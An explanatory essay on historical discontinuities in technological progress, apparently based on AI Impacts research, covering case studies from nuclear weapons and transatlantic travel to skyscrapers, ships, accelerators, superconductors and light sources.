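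The critics seem right about the power of the weapon. Energy per kilogram was an obvious measure before anyone thought of a nuclear bomb, and factories didn't make a series of steadily stronger explosives before Fat Man. The power of the largest single bomb, another obvious measure, also jumped. President Truman said the Hiroshima bomb had over 2,000 times the blast power of the largest bomb used before it, in the statement that opens *The Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, a report by the Manhattan Project's army administration. Christiano himself thinks the arguments for a jump are much stronger here than for any other technology, because the gap between chemical and nuclear energy is so wide.

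The build-up matters more for who could have predicted the bomb. An official who knew about the factories in 1944 had good reason to expect a new kind of weapon within a year or two, while an outsider who knew only the history of explosives did not. Grace suggests that forecasters can avoid some surprises by looking for measures that don't change abruptly, but they have to choose the measure before the event. Cost per ton of TNT equivalent would have been a reasonable choice in 1935, and it might have changed fairly smoothly through 1945, but nobody has found good enough price data to tell.

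## Records for speed and altitude in travel, weapons and messages

Five of the ten events that Grace judged to be large, clear jumps set records for speed or altitude. They are the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop flight across it, the first intercontinental missile and a German gun from the First World War. Unlike nuclear weapons, none of them depended on a newly discovered source of energy. The cables, the flight and the missile used technologies that already worked over shorter distances. Once these technologies could cross the ocean, they were far faster than anything that had crossed it before.

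### From sail to steam to aircraft

For more than four centuries after Columbus, the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. AI Impacts collected the highest average speeds it could find for that period, and the first jump in its list has little to do with technology. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, averaged 5.8 knots (nautical miles an hour), which was 1,465 years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts attributes this to ordinary variation between crossings, an experienced crew and the fact that they reached their intended destination this time. For the next three and a half centuries, the best source is a database of over 36,000 slave voyages. Only three of them set records, at speeds high enough to suggest errors in the data, so AI Impacts doesn't look for jumps in those years.

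Korzekwa notes that the first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. Regular steamship services began in the late 1830s with crossings of more than ten days, and engineers cut this to about six days by the 1870s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. There are many speed records from 1841 to 1909 because shipping companies wanted the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service. Only one of these record holders, the *Oregon* in 1884, was at least ten years ahead of the trend.

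In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified bomber. They took about 16 hours and averaged 106 knots, about 80 knots faster than the ocean liner record of about 26. AI Impacts' figure of 351 years for this jump implies that liners had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year. At that rate, gaining 80 knots would take about 360 years, and ten years had already passed since the last liner record.

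Later aircraft produced four more jumps, each 19 to 25 years ahead of the past trend. The last came in 1974, when the SR-71, an American spy plane, crossed the Atlantic at 1,569 knots.

The jump in 1919 was a poor predictor of when travellers would switch from ships to planes. Alcock and Brown took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed at the end. Companies began to abandon their ocean liner services only in the 1950s.

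### The threshold effect

A vehicle can set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic only if it has enough range, which for a non-stop flight was about 1,600 miles. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet. Over the next sixteen years, designers increased both speed and range, but the gains in speed didn't affect the Atlantic record because no plane could make the trip. Because of this threshold effect, the record reflected all the earlier gains in speed at once when planes finally had enough range.

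The Wright brothers' 1903 plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the record liner in 1909. Grace estimates that if the plane could have held that speed across the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of ships. It would probably not have been ahead at all if she had compared its top speed with theirs. The plane that crossed in 1919 averaged 122 miles an hour. Going from 30 to 122 in sixteen years is an average gain of less than six miles an hour a year, so the jump didn't require any sudden improvement in planes.

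The large jump did require planes to be gaining speed faster than ships, and to reach the necessary range late. If early planes had been able to cross the Atlantic at low speed, they would have beaten the liners by a small margin and then pulled away, and the record would have shown a change in growth rate instead. Something like this nearly happened. The first flight across the Atlantic, a few weeks before Alcock and Brown's, made several stops and took more than ten days, so the liners were still faster, although its longest hop covered over half the ocean in about 15 hours.

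Records that a new machine can attempt immediately offer a rough test of this explanation. Airspeed is one such record, since a plane can set it without flying far. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one jump of more than ten years' progress between 1903 and 1976. The Fairey Delta 2 made that jump in 1956, and it equaled 19 years of progress at the earlier rate, or about 300 miles an hour. RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2* describes the plane as a British research aircraft for studying flight near and above the speed of sound.

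Even that jump may be partly due to the rules for official records. AI Impacts used only these records, which it understands to cover only aircraft that take off under their own power. This excludes American rocket planes launched in midair from larger aircraft, though some of these rocket planes had already flown faster than the Fairey Delta 2.

A new kind of vehicle can also compete for the land speed record from its first run. Jet-propelled cars took the record from wheel-driven cars in 1964, and no wheel-driven car has held it since. AI Impacts (2019) finds jumps of more than ten years only when it divides the history into several lines, and all of them came from later jet cars, not the first one. So a completely new means of propulsion led to at most moderate jumps where there was no threshold to cross. These are only two records, but they fit Grace's explanation of the Atlantic flight.

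### Why an ocean-crossing missile has to be fast

In August 1957, the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Until then, the fastest way to get a weapon across the Atlantic was by plane, so the record for weapons was the same as the record for passengers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the R-7 travelled at about 10,000 knots, about 500 years ahead of the trend. By Grace's rough calculation, the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from around 14 hours to 24 minutes.

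AI Impacts isn't sure how fast the R-7 was, but considers 5,000 knots the lowest likely speed. Even at that speed, the jump would equal roughly 240 years of progress at the earlier rate, assuming a linear trend that fits the published estimates. The jump would be under 100 years only if the missile flew slower than 2,314 knots, and a missile that slow would normally fall into the sea.

The reason is that a ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts, like a thrown stone. Suppose that the Earth is flat and has no air, and that the missile takes off at 45 degrees, the angle that gives the longest range for a given launch speed. Its horizontal and upward speeds are then equal, and we can call each of them u. Gravity (g) stops the climb after u/g seconds, and the fall takes equally long, so the missile is in the air for 2u/g seconds. The distance it covers (R) is its horizontal speed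 multiplied by that time:

R = u × 2u/g = 2u²/g

Rearranging gives the horizontal speed that the missile needs:

u = √(gR/2)

For a crossing of 1,600 miles, or about 2,575 kilometres, this speed is around 3,550 metres per second, or 6,900 knots. Grace rounds it to 7,000 knots, which would by itself have been a jump of over 300 years. Distance is proportional to the square of speed, so a missile with a third of the speed covers a ninth of the distance, and at 2,314 knots it would travel less than 300 kilometres.

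A missile launched more steeply stays in the air longer, so it can cross the ocean at a lower horizontal speed, but it needs a more powerful rocket. To cross at 2,314 knots, it would have to leave the ground more than twice as fast as it would at 45 degrees. The first country to build a missile that can barely cross an ocean is unlikely to launch it that steeply.

A slow plane can cross the Atlantic if it carries enough fuel, but a ballistic missile gets its range from its speed, so it must be fast to cross. The jump in speed still wasn't inevitable. If planes had been approaching 7,000 knots by the time rockets could cross, the first missile to do so would have been only slightly faster.

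### Whether anyone could have seen these jumps coming

Extrapolating from past Atlantic crossings would have missed both jumps, but there were other signs that a flight was coming. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for a transatlantic flight before the First World War and suspended it until the war ended. Several teams were preparing to fly in 1919, so a crossing by air can't have surprised anyone who followed aviation.

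Grace argues that people could also have predicted the missile's jump by watching rockets get faster. In 1944, Germany fired a V-2 rocket almost straight up, and it reached 174.6 kilometres. Climbing that high takes a speed of about 3,600 knots, more than a third of the roughly 9,800 knots a missile needs at launch to cross the Atlantic. The fastest plane on that route in 1945 averaged 288 knots. A forecaster with these numbers could have been confident that the first missile to cross the ocean would break the speed record by a huge margin.

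The date was much harder to predict. The Soviet Union began a large missile programme using German technology in May 1946, according to RussianSpaceWeb. In the United States, officials thought ballistic missiles were the best long-term option but doubted that anyone could yet build one to carry a three-tonne nuclear weapon 9,300 kilometres. Weapons and Warfare's *The US ICBM Programme* says the air force turned instead to cruise missiles, which fly like pilotless planes.

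One forecast from the time correctly predicted when a vehicle would reach orbital speed. In 1953, a research office of the US Air Force plotted the speeds of the fastest vehicles in history and extended the curve. According to The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, the curve pointed to orbital speed within four years, which even the forecasters found hard to believe. In October 1957, an R-7 rocket put the satellite Sputnik into orbit at 18,000 miles an hour (Air Force Magazine, 2007).

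This success is less impressive given what else the same method predicted. The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine wrote about the curve in 1961, in an essay that appeared online in 2011 as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*. He read it as also showing that people would travel at nearly infinite speed by 1982. Applying the same reasoning to life expectancy, he concluded that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. Extrapolating a curve that rises ever more steeply will predict some real jumps and many that never happen. The calculation for missiles is better evidence because it rests on what rockets could already do and what physics requires.

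### Two telegraph cables

People were already using telegraphs on land in the 1850s, but messages could cross the Atlantic only by ship, which took at least nine days. The first cable between Europe and North America began carrying messages in August 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* calculates that the 1858 cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend and that its 1866 replacement was 1,335 years ahead.

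Both figures are for a 140-character message, a length AI Impacts chose somewhat arbitrarily. The length matters because a telegraph takes longer to send a longer message, while a ship carries a long letter as quickly as a short one. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting to President Buchanan took 16 hours. His 149-word reply took ten hours, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). At those two rates, the cable would have taken the following times.

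| Length of message | At the rate of the Queen's greeting | At the rate of Buchanan's reply | By the fastest ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words (about 140 characters) | 4 hours | 1.7 hours | 9 days |
| 98 words | 16 hours | 6.6 hours | 9 days |
| 500 words | 3.4 days | 1.4 days | 9 days |
| 1,400 words | 9.5 days | 3.9 days | 9 days |
| 3,500 words | 24 days | 9.8 days | 9 days |

Grace notes that at the slower rate, a ship would have been faster than the cable for any message longer than about 1,400 words. If the earlier trend was linear and the cable always worked at the slower rate, the jump shrinks with message length, from 2,085 years for 140 characters to about 500 years for the Queen's 98 words and little more than ten years for a 1,000-word letter.

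The cable also worked for only three to six weeks, depending on the account. Its signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. One engineer tried to solve this by raising the voltage, which ruined the insulation after about 400 messages.

A lack of support caused most of the eight-year wait for a replacement. The public had lost confidence in the scheme, and Cyrus Field, who led all five attempts to lay a cable, couldn't raise enough money until 1864. The next cable snapped in 1865 after the ship had laid more than a thousand miles of it. The *Great Eastern* laid a working one in 1866, and it stayed in use until faster cables replaced it in 1869 and 1873, according to American Heritage's *Time Machine*. Grace thinks Field's persistence may have changed the date of fast transatlantic communication by years but had little effect on the size of either jump, which depended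 on how much faster electrical signals were than ships.

AI Impacts had expected a jump to be more likely in a record limited to the Atlantic, because such a record excludes methods that worked only on land or over short distances. Its *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) supports this with a broader measure, finding no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015 in data capacity multiplied by distance across all kinds of telecommunications.

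### Altitude and the choice of objects

The jumps in altitude records depend heavily on whether we include balloons, shells, rockets, kites or people on mountains. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) counts any object that people send up from the ground, even by accident, and measures its height from the launch site. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) counts only people, including mountaineers, and measures their height from sea level.

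| Year | Record | Height | Jump for any object | Jump for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1784 | Balloon | 4 km | 1,032 years | not a record |
| 1803 | Balloon | 7.3 km | 1,693 years | not measured |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | 42.3 km | 227 years | not eligible |
| 1942 | V-2 rocket | 85 km | 120 years | not eligible |
| 1944 | V-2 rocket | 174.6 km | 11 years | not eligible |
| 1957 | Metal pellets | 864,000 km after a day | 35 years | not eligible |
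| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin | 327 km | not a record | 23 years |
| 1968 | Apollo 8 | 377,349 km | not a record | 5 years |

The altitude record jumped in 1784, when a balloon reached 4,000 metres. According to PBS's *A Short History of Ballooning*, a tethered balloon had lifted a passenger to 250 feet in October 1783, and two men made the first free flight, at 500 feet, that November. In December, a hydrogen balloon reached 2,700 metres. The 1783 flights don't count as a jump because, by AI Impacts' estimate, an explosion in a gunpowder store in 1280 had already thrown debris to about 2,500 metres. Kites may have flown almost as high.

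The 1803 jump is more doubtful. It relies on Étienne Robertson's own claim that he climbed above 7,000 metres over Hamburg. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, sceptics noted his outlandish description of the effects of high altitude and questioned whether such a small balloon could have carried two people so high. Grace doesn't include either balloon among the large, clear jumps.

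Grace includes the Paris Gun, which Germany used in 1918 to shell Paris from about 75 miles away. Its shells were small, its barrel wore out quickly and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Grace suggests that armies might have been able to build such a gun for some time but had no reason to until Germany wanted to frighten the people of Paris. If so, the jump came from a change in what Germany wanted, not from crossing a threshold. AI Impacts may be missing some military records from before 1918, but it thinks that including them would probably still leave a jump of at least ten years.

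The Treaty of Versailles banned the Paris Gun, so the German army turned to rockets as a replacement and eventually built the V-2. The first V-2 record was about twice the height of the Paris Gun's, a jump equal to 120 years of progress at the previous rate. In October 1957, the scientist Fritz Zwicky used a rocket and explosive charges to fire centimetre-sized pellets into orbit around the Sun. Within a day they were over 600 times farther away than anything launched before them, but this equalled only 35 years of progress because rockets had made the trend much steeper. The jump is 66 years if we count the full distance the pellets eventually reached as though they had reached it immediately. AI Impacts admits that it could easily have missed the pellets if it had looked only at space probes.

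The altitude record for people has a much smoother history. Around 1500, Inca climbers sacrificed three children at the top of Llullaillaco, a 6,739-metre mountain in the Andes. The balloon of 1784 stayed far below that height, and the altitude Robertson claimed is only 8% above it. Gagarin's flight is the only jump of more than ten years' progress since 1800. It was a jump of 23 years, or five if measured against the recent, rapid progress of the X-15 rocket plane. Apollo 8 carried its crew about 275 times higher than anyone had been. That was five years of progress if the trend begins with the flights of 1964, and 19 if it begins with Gagarin's.

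## The size of buildings, bridges, ships and accelerators

Records for the size of objects jump unusually often, and new technology explains only part of this. A builder can sometimes make the tallest tower or the largest ship by spending more on existing technology, whereas setting an aircraft altitude record takes a better aircraft.

### Pyramids and cathedrals

Around 4000 BC, the tallest known structure was the Anu Ziggurat, a 13-metre temple platform in what is now Iraq. The record had taken about 6,000 years to rise from 5 metres to 13. Around 2650 BC, the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt reached 62.5 metres. At the earlier growth rate of 0.016% a year, that increase would have taken about 9,900 years. It took 1,350, so the pyramid was about 8,500 years early, which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* rounds to 9,000.

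This result depends on a few old and uncertain heights. Grace is puzzled by the 13-metre figure, because the temple on top of the ziggurat looks about as tall as the platform. If the whole structure was 26 metres tall, Djoser's lead falls to about 1,800 years, which would still be a large jump.

Four more pyramids broke the record within about a century, ending with the Great Pyramid of Giza at 146.5 metres. The World Economic Forum (2019) credits one pharaoh, Sneferu, with the vision behind three of them. The pyramid at Meidum collapsed, so his builders reduced the slope of the next one partway up to prevent another collapse. AI Impacts calculated that Meidum was another 1,000 years ahead of the trend, but Grace doesn't count it as a clear jump, because it's hard to say what anyone should have expected after Djoser. She sees the whole episode as a change in growth rate that started with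 a jump.

After that, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral's 160-metre spire passed the Great Pyramid in 1311. Ott, writing for History.com, explains that pointed arches and flying buttresses had allowed Gothic builders to make much taller churches. But Lincoln was only 9% taller than the pyramid, and no structure was more than 20% taller than the pyramid until the Eiffel Tower in 1889.

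### Three records for height

The size of a jump in height depends on which structures count. AI Impacts measured jumps in several records, including the tallest structure ever, the tallest structure standing at the time (excluding masts held up by cables), and the tallest building, meaning a structure where people live or work.

| Structure | Height | Years ahead, tallest ever | Years ahead, tallest standing | Years ahead, tallest building |
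|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | 62.5 m | about 9,000 | about 9,000 | not a building |
| Washington Monument, 1884 | 169 m | 106 | under 10 | not a building |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | 300 m | about 10,000 | 54 | not a building |
| Singer Building, 1908 | 187 m | not a record | not a record | 383 |
| Empire State Building, 1931 | 381 m | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| Burj Khalifa, 2009 | 828 m | under 10 | 35 | 90 |

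The Eiffel Tower beat the previous record by 131 metres on both of the first two measures. The height of the tallest structure ever built had grown by about 164 metres in nearly 12,000 years, or 1.4 centimetres a year. At that pace, another 131 metres would take over nine thousand years. But storms and fires had destroyed the tallest medieval spires, so in 1874 the tallest structure still standing was only 147 metres high. By 1884 that record had risen to 169 metres, a gain of 2.2 metres a year. At that pace, another 131 metres would take 59 years. The tower was finished after five, so it was 54 years ahead of the trend on this measure.

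The lower figure is more useful because it reflects how quickly people were building upwards at the time, but it relies on a trend of just ten years. The "standing" record also produces some absurd jumps. When Rouen Cathedral took the record in 1876, it was only 3.7 metres taller than the previous holder, but this counts as a 307-year jump because the record had barely moved for centuries.

The Burj Khalifa in Dubai looks most impressive when compared only with other buildings, the tallest of which had been the 509-metre Taipei 101. The tallest freestanding structure had been a 553-metre tower in Toronto, which had held that record for over thirty years. Television and radio masts had already passed 600 metres, and when structures of all kinds are counted, the Burj Khalifa was no more than ten years ahead of the past trend.

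The next tallest building may not count as a jump. Saudi Arabia's Jeddah Tower should pass the Burj Khalifa's height around the third quarter of 2028 and eventually reach 1,000 metres, according to Kim (2026), in *Future world's tallest tower faces El Niño challenge*. Only the Burj Khalifa has beaten the previous record by as much. But the Burj Khalifa made the trend steeper, and almost two decades will have passed since it was finished, so by AI Impacts' method the Jeddah Tower would be only eight or nine years ahead of the trend.

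### The *Great Eastern*

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was 211 metres long. The *Persia*, the largest ship in the world in 1855, was about 121 metres long. A ship 1.74 times as long, with the same proportions, is also 1.74 times as wide and as deep, so it weighs about 5.3 times as much.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses the Royal Navy's largest battleships as a proxy, because it has no long series for ships in general. One of its measures is an old estimate of cargo capacity, based on length and width in feet:

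tonnage = (length − 3/5 × width) × width × (width / 2) / 94

The old formula gives 22,990 tons for the *Great Eastern*, which was 692 feet long and 82 feet wide. The naval record had risen from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, or about 0.43% a year. At that rate, reaching 22,990 tons would take another 419 years. The ship took only three, so it was 416 years early. Using its actual weight instead gives a jump of 407 years, so the old formula isn't responsible for the jump. If we assume linear growth in tonnage, the jump is nearly 1,800 years.

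Warships are a reasonable comparison for a passenger ship because the *Persia* was only about 4% larger than the largest warship of 1855. The record for all ships was always at least as high as the naval record, and by 1855 the two were almost equal, so the overall record can't have been growing much faster than the naval one. The *Great Eastern* must therefore have been at least roughly as far ahead of the overall trend as it was ahead of the naval trend. The main remaining risk is that someone launched another giant ship between 1855 and 1858, but AI Impacts doesn't know of one.

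The choice of curve is a bigger problem. Naval ships were growing faster and faster, and AI Impacts found that a hyperbola fits their tonnage well:

1 / tonnage³ = c × year + d

Here c and d are constants, and c is negative. The left side therefore falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero around 1869, when the predicted ship becomes infinitely large. On this curve, naval ships would have matched the *Great Eastern* about 11 years after its launch, less than a month before their predicted size became infinite. A ship ten times as big would also have been about 11 years early. The figure for weight is similar, at 13 years. These figures mostly measure how much time was left before the curve broke down, so they don't show that the *Great Eastern* was a small departure from the past trend.

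The hyperbola describes the earlier naval data better. Measured against it, the Royal Navy's ships show no jumps of more than ten years. Under the usual assumptions, they show eleven such jumps in tonnage and six in weight. But AI Impacts can't explain why ships would follow a hyperbola, and they soon stopped following it. HMS *Inflexible*, in 1876, had a tonnage of only 8,946. Other ships didn't exceed the *Great Eastern*'s internal volume until 1901 or its passenger capacity until 1913. Both dates are much later than the hyperbola implied, but much earlier than the exponential curve implied.

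Sempere's separate study, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, compares the length of the *Great Eastern* with that of European passenger ships from the nineteenth century onwards, and checks the result against a list of large sailing vessels. The ship stands out in both comparisons. Sempere warns that he noticed the case because it was so surprising, so it can't show how common such ships are. He thinks it may show that one person who ignores economic incentives can cause a sizeable jump.

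The ship's economics were bad. Brunel designed it to take 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling, but there was never enough traffic on the route to the East. The owners put it on the Atlantic instead, where it was slower than its rivals. Its first American venture brought in $120,000. The company had expected $700,000, and owed $5,000 a day in interest. After the ship hit a rock, no dry dock in the United States was big enough for the repairs. The owners sold it in 1864, and it spent the next ten years laying cables.

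### Ambition, money and materials

Iron alone doesn't explain the *Great Eastern*'s size, because the *Persia* also had an iron hull and was hardly bigger than wooden warships. Iron raised the limit on ship size, and Brunel chose to build much closer to that limit than anyone else. When the limit is far above the record, one ambitious person with enough money can cause a jump without inventing very much.

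Sometimes the new material matters more. HMS *Warrior*, one of the first two armoured warships with iron hulls, was 77 years ahead of the naval trend in tonnage when it appeared in 1860. Shipbuilders had recently tried to build very long wooden warships, and the strain opened the seams of their hulls. The navy had strong reasons to want bigger ships, so iron plausibly allowed an immediate increase in size.

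For skyscrapers, the best evidence that demand matters comes from comparing Chicago and New York, whose builders presumably knew much the same engineering. Chicago limited its buildings to 130 feet in 1893, while New York had no such limit. According to the Council on Vertical Urbanism, an organisation that studies tall buildings, New York developers realised that height was good advertising, and six of the city's buildings became the world's tallest between 1890 and the First World War.

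Barr (2017) describes developers as choosing a building's height partly on costs and rents and partly to compete symbolically. Before the Second World War, heights tended to rise and fall with the business cycle. Engineers still know how to build tall buildings in a recession, so these swings must have come largely from money and confidence. *Tall Tales of Transformation* (2023) examines 35 buildings whose planned height changed by at least 50 metres after construction started, in some cases because of economic conditions or aviation rules.

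Builders can add height almost entirely for prestige. Walter Chrysler, the car manufacturer, asked for the tallest building in the world, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The builders secretly assembled a 38-metre spire inside the Chrysler Building and raised it to beat a rival tower at 40 Wall Street. The Empire State Building overtook both in 1931. The George Washington Bridge also set a record that year, but at a crossing where a bridge was unusually valuable.

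The weakness of this explanation is that we can attribute almost any huge object to someone's ambition afterwards, but it's hard to establish how large an object people could have built decades earlier. The Great Pyramid is the most convincing case, because people reached its height with ancient methods, yet no one exceeded it for thousands of years.

### Why particle accelerators had no jumps

Particle accelerators use electric and magnetic fields to bring particles to very high speeds. Physicists have moved from cyclotrons, where particles spiral outwards, to synchrotrons, which keep them in a ring, and colliders, where two beams meet head-on. If new designs generally caused jumps, we might expect several here.

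AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2019) found no jump of more than ten years' progress at the past rate. It used data from a chart in a Cornell University physics course to calculate the energy of each particle, the energy available in a collision, and the Lorentz factor (a measure of how strongly time slows for a moving particle). Each measure followed a single exponential trend.

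One possible reason is that accelerators are built mainly to reach high energies, since collisions with more energy can create heavier particles. Physicists had good reason to push each machine about as far as their budget and methods allowed, which left few easy ways to make a large jump all at once. A larger ship, by contrast, is only useful if there are enough passengers or cargo to fill it.

The history of buildings gives this idea mixed support. Once New York's developers were competing for height, new records came in fairly small steps, and from 1910 until the Burj Khalifa no building was more than 13 years ahead of the trend. Sempere similarly thinks competition between liner companies prevented later jumps in ship size. But the Burj Khalifa was 90 years ahead, even though developers had been competing for the record for a century.

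Another reason for the contrast is that when a trend is fast, it takes a much bigger step to get years ahead of it. The highest particle energy rose from under a million electronvolts in the early 1930s to nearly seven trillion at the Large Hadron Collider, or roughly 19% a year. At that rate, an accelerator built a year after the last record would need about seven times its energy to count as a ten-year jump. The Royal Navy's ships grew by 0.43% a year, so a 5% increase in tonnage would have been enough. A sixfold increase like the *Great Eastern*'s would have put an accelerator only about seven years ahead.

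The accelerators show that a field can go through several new designs and stay close to its trend. We can't conclude from them that pursuing a goal directly prevents jumps, because they also differ from ships and buildings in speed of progress, funding and length of history. A fairer test would compare many trends that grew at similar rates but received different amounts of direct effort. Grace lists the effect of direct effort among the questions AI Impacts has yet to answer.

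## Superconductors, light sources and medicines

Among superconductors, light sources and syphilis treatments, Grace found only one large, clear jump, which came from a ceramic superconductor in 1987. Physics and medicine are natural places to look for jumps because their records, unlike records for size, often depend on a discovery.

### The warmest superconductors

An electric current normally loses energy because the material it flows through resists it. Superconductors are materials that lose this resistance entirely below a threshold temperature, so a current can circulate in a closed loop without a battery. They also push magnetic fields out of their interior. Physicists measure the threshold temperature in kelvin (K), a scale that starts at absolute zero. Room temperature is around 295 K.

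The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, in mercury at 4.2 K. By 1974 the record temperature for a superconductor was 23.2 K, an average gain of 0.3 K a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* finds one jump in that period, when niobium nitride reached 16 K in 1941, a gain equal to 14 years of progress at the earlier rate.

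Many physicists thought the record couldn't go much higher, and put the limit at about 30 K. Their reasoning started from BCS theory, which John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published in 1957. Electrons normally repel each other, but in a cold metal, vibrations of the crystal can draw them into pairs that move through the metal without losing energy. Heat breaks up the pairs. They can survive at higher temperatures if the electrons interact more strongly with the vibrations, but in the metals known at the time, too strong an interaction tended to make the crystal unstable.

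In 1986, researchers found superconductivity at about 35 K in a ceramic containing lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. This was 26 years ahead of the trend, though Grace thinks it was surprising mainly because of the theory and the unusual material. The following year, a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93 K. It was the first superconductor to work above 77 K, the boiling point of nitrogen, so engineers could cool it with liquid nitrogen instead of much more expensive liquid helium.

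The record temperature for superconductivity had risen by 30.8 K in the 75 years to 1986, or 0.41 K a year. At that rate, another 58 K would have taken 141 years. YBa2Cu3O7 added it in one year, so it was 140 years early. Later in 1987, a ceramic containing bismuth reached 105 K, which AI Impacts counts as a further ten-year jump.

On an exponential trend, YBa2Cu3O7 would have been only about 34 years early, and the 1986 ceramic about three. But the straight line fits the earlier data better, because progress had been slowing. The record temperature rose by about 0.39 K a year until 1941 and by 0.22 K a year from then until 1974.

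### Superconductors since 1993

The record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure reached 133 K in 1993, with a ceramic containing mercury, and then stood for more than thirty years. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues raised it to 151 K with the same material (*Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, 2026). Physicists had known since 1994 that squeezing this ceramic raises the temperature at which it superconducts, to as much as 164 K. The team squeezed tiny crystals to more than 100,000 times atmospheric pressure, cooled them to 4.2 K and released the pressure suddenly, which preserved much of the gain.

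The improvement is fragile. One sample kept nearly all of the improvement for at least three days at 77 K, but another's transition temperature fell from 147 K to 143 K after the sample warmed to room temperature. Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* describes the field as known for slow, steady progress. That description doesn't fit well with either the leap of 1987 or the three decades without a new record.

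Materials kept under enormous pressure superconduct at much higher temperatures. A compound of hydrogen and sulphur reached 203 K in 2015, and one of hydrogen and lanthanum reached 250 to 260 K in 2019 (Dumé, 2025, *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures*). Song, Ma and colleagues added scandium and reported superconductivity at 298 K, at about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure (2025, *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*).

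Physicists think these hydrogen compounds superconduct by the mechanism in BCS theory, so the expected ceiling of 30 K wasn't a limit of the mechanism. Hydrogen is the lightest element and interacts strongly with electrons, both of which favour a high threshold temperature.

AI Impacts puts the rate of progress after 1986 at 5.7 K a year. The table applies both this rate and the older one to the later records. It uses 250 K for the 2019 record and takes the 164 K reached in 1994 as the starting point for the high-pressure records.

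| New record | Gain | Time since last record | At 5.7 K a year | At 0.41 K a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 151 K, ordinary pressure, 2026 | 18 K | 33 years | 30 years late | 11 years early |
| 203 K, high pressure, 2015 | 39 K | 21 years | 14 years late | 74 years early |
| 250 K, high pressure, 2019 | 47 K | 4 years | 4 years early | 111 years early |
| 298 K, high pressure, 2025 | 48 K | 6 years | 2 years early | 111 years early |

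All of the later records are jumps when measured against the rate before 1986, but none is when measured against the faster rate. The faster rate suits the high-pressure records better, since progress had sped up long before 2015. It is less clearly the right choice for ordinary pressure, where the record had stalled. But even at the average rate from 1911 to 1993, about 1.6 K a year, the record would have reached its 2026 level more than twenty years earlier.

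The 298 K result needs further tests. Song and colleagues measured zero resistance and showed that a magnetic field lowered the threshold, as it should in a superconductor. However, their samples were too small to check directly whether the material expels magnetic fields. Sven Friedemann, a physicist at the University of Bristol who wasn't involved, told Dumé that the measurements strongly suggest superconductivity but leave some doubt about which compound is responsible.

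Caution is reasonable because other striking claims have failed. Chemical Processing's *AI accelerates search for higher temperature superconductors* describes the excitement in 2023 when South Korean researchers claimed to have found a superconductor that was stable at room temperature. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce it. Deng and colleagues saw signs of superconductivity at 172 K in one of their samples but couldn't repeat the result. According to Naru News' *What is superconductivity*, nobody had confirmed a room-temperature superconductor as of late November 2026.

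### The argon flash and the laser

The intensity of light is the power it delivers per unit area, so a source can be made more intense by increasing its power or by focusing its light on a smaller spot. For most of history, the most intense light people could produce was focused sunlight. Lenses can't make sunlight more intense than it is at the sun's surface, and in practice they reach about half that intensity.

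AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* finds one jump of about 1,000 years, from a device invented during the Manhattan Project. Scientists needed extremely bright, short flashes to photograph explosives compressing plutonium. They surrounded a high explosive with argon gas, and the shock wave heated the gas to about 25,000 K. Arc lamps, which pass an electric current through a gas, reached only 4,000 to 5,000 K. The light from a hot, glowing surface increases with the fourth power of its temperature, so doubling the temperature gives 16 times as much light.

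Grace doesn't consider this jump robust, and the data before it are thin. The trend starts with burning glasses in 424 BC, which AI Impacts assumes were just strong enough to start a fire. The next sources are burning magnesium, available from 1808, and a mercury arc lamp from 1936. If nothing had improved between those two dates, the arc lamp would itself be a large jump. AI Impacts thinks arc lamps probably improved gradually, but it didn't study their history closely.

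How far the argon flash jumped ahead of the trend depends heavily on the trend's starting date. AI Impacts estimates that light intensity grew by at most about 0.4% a year between 424 BC and 1943, or one doubling every 170 years or so. At that rate, a thousand years of progress is about six doublings. Korzekwa estimates that intensity doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, which would produce six doublings in only sixty years. This second estimate includes the argon flash itself, so it overstates the earlier pace. Still, the flash may have been well under a century ahead of the trend since 1800.

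The laser is much more famous, but AI Impacts finds no jump of more than ten years when it appeared in 1960. One reason is that the first laser was weak. Korzekwa notes that its spot was too dim to photograph for publication. Theodore Maiman won the race to build one partly because his rivals were trying more useful designs that were harder to get right.

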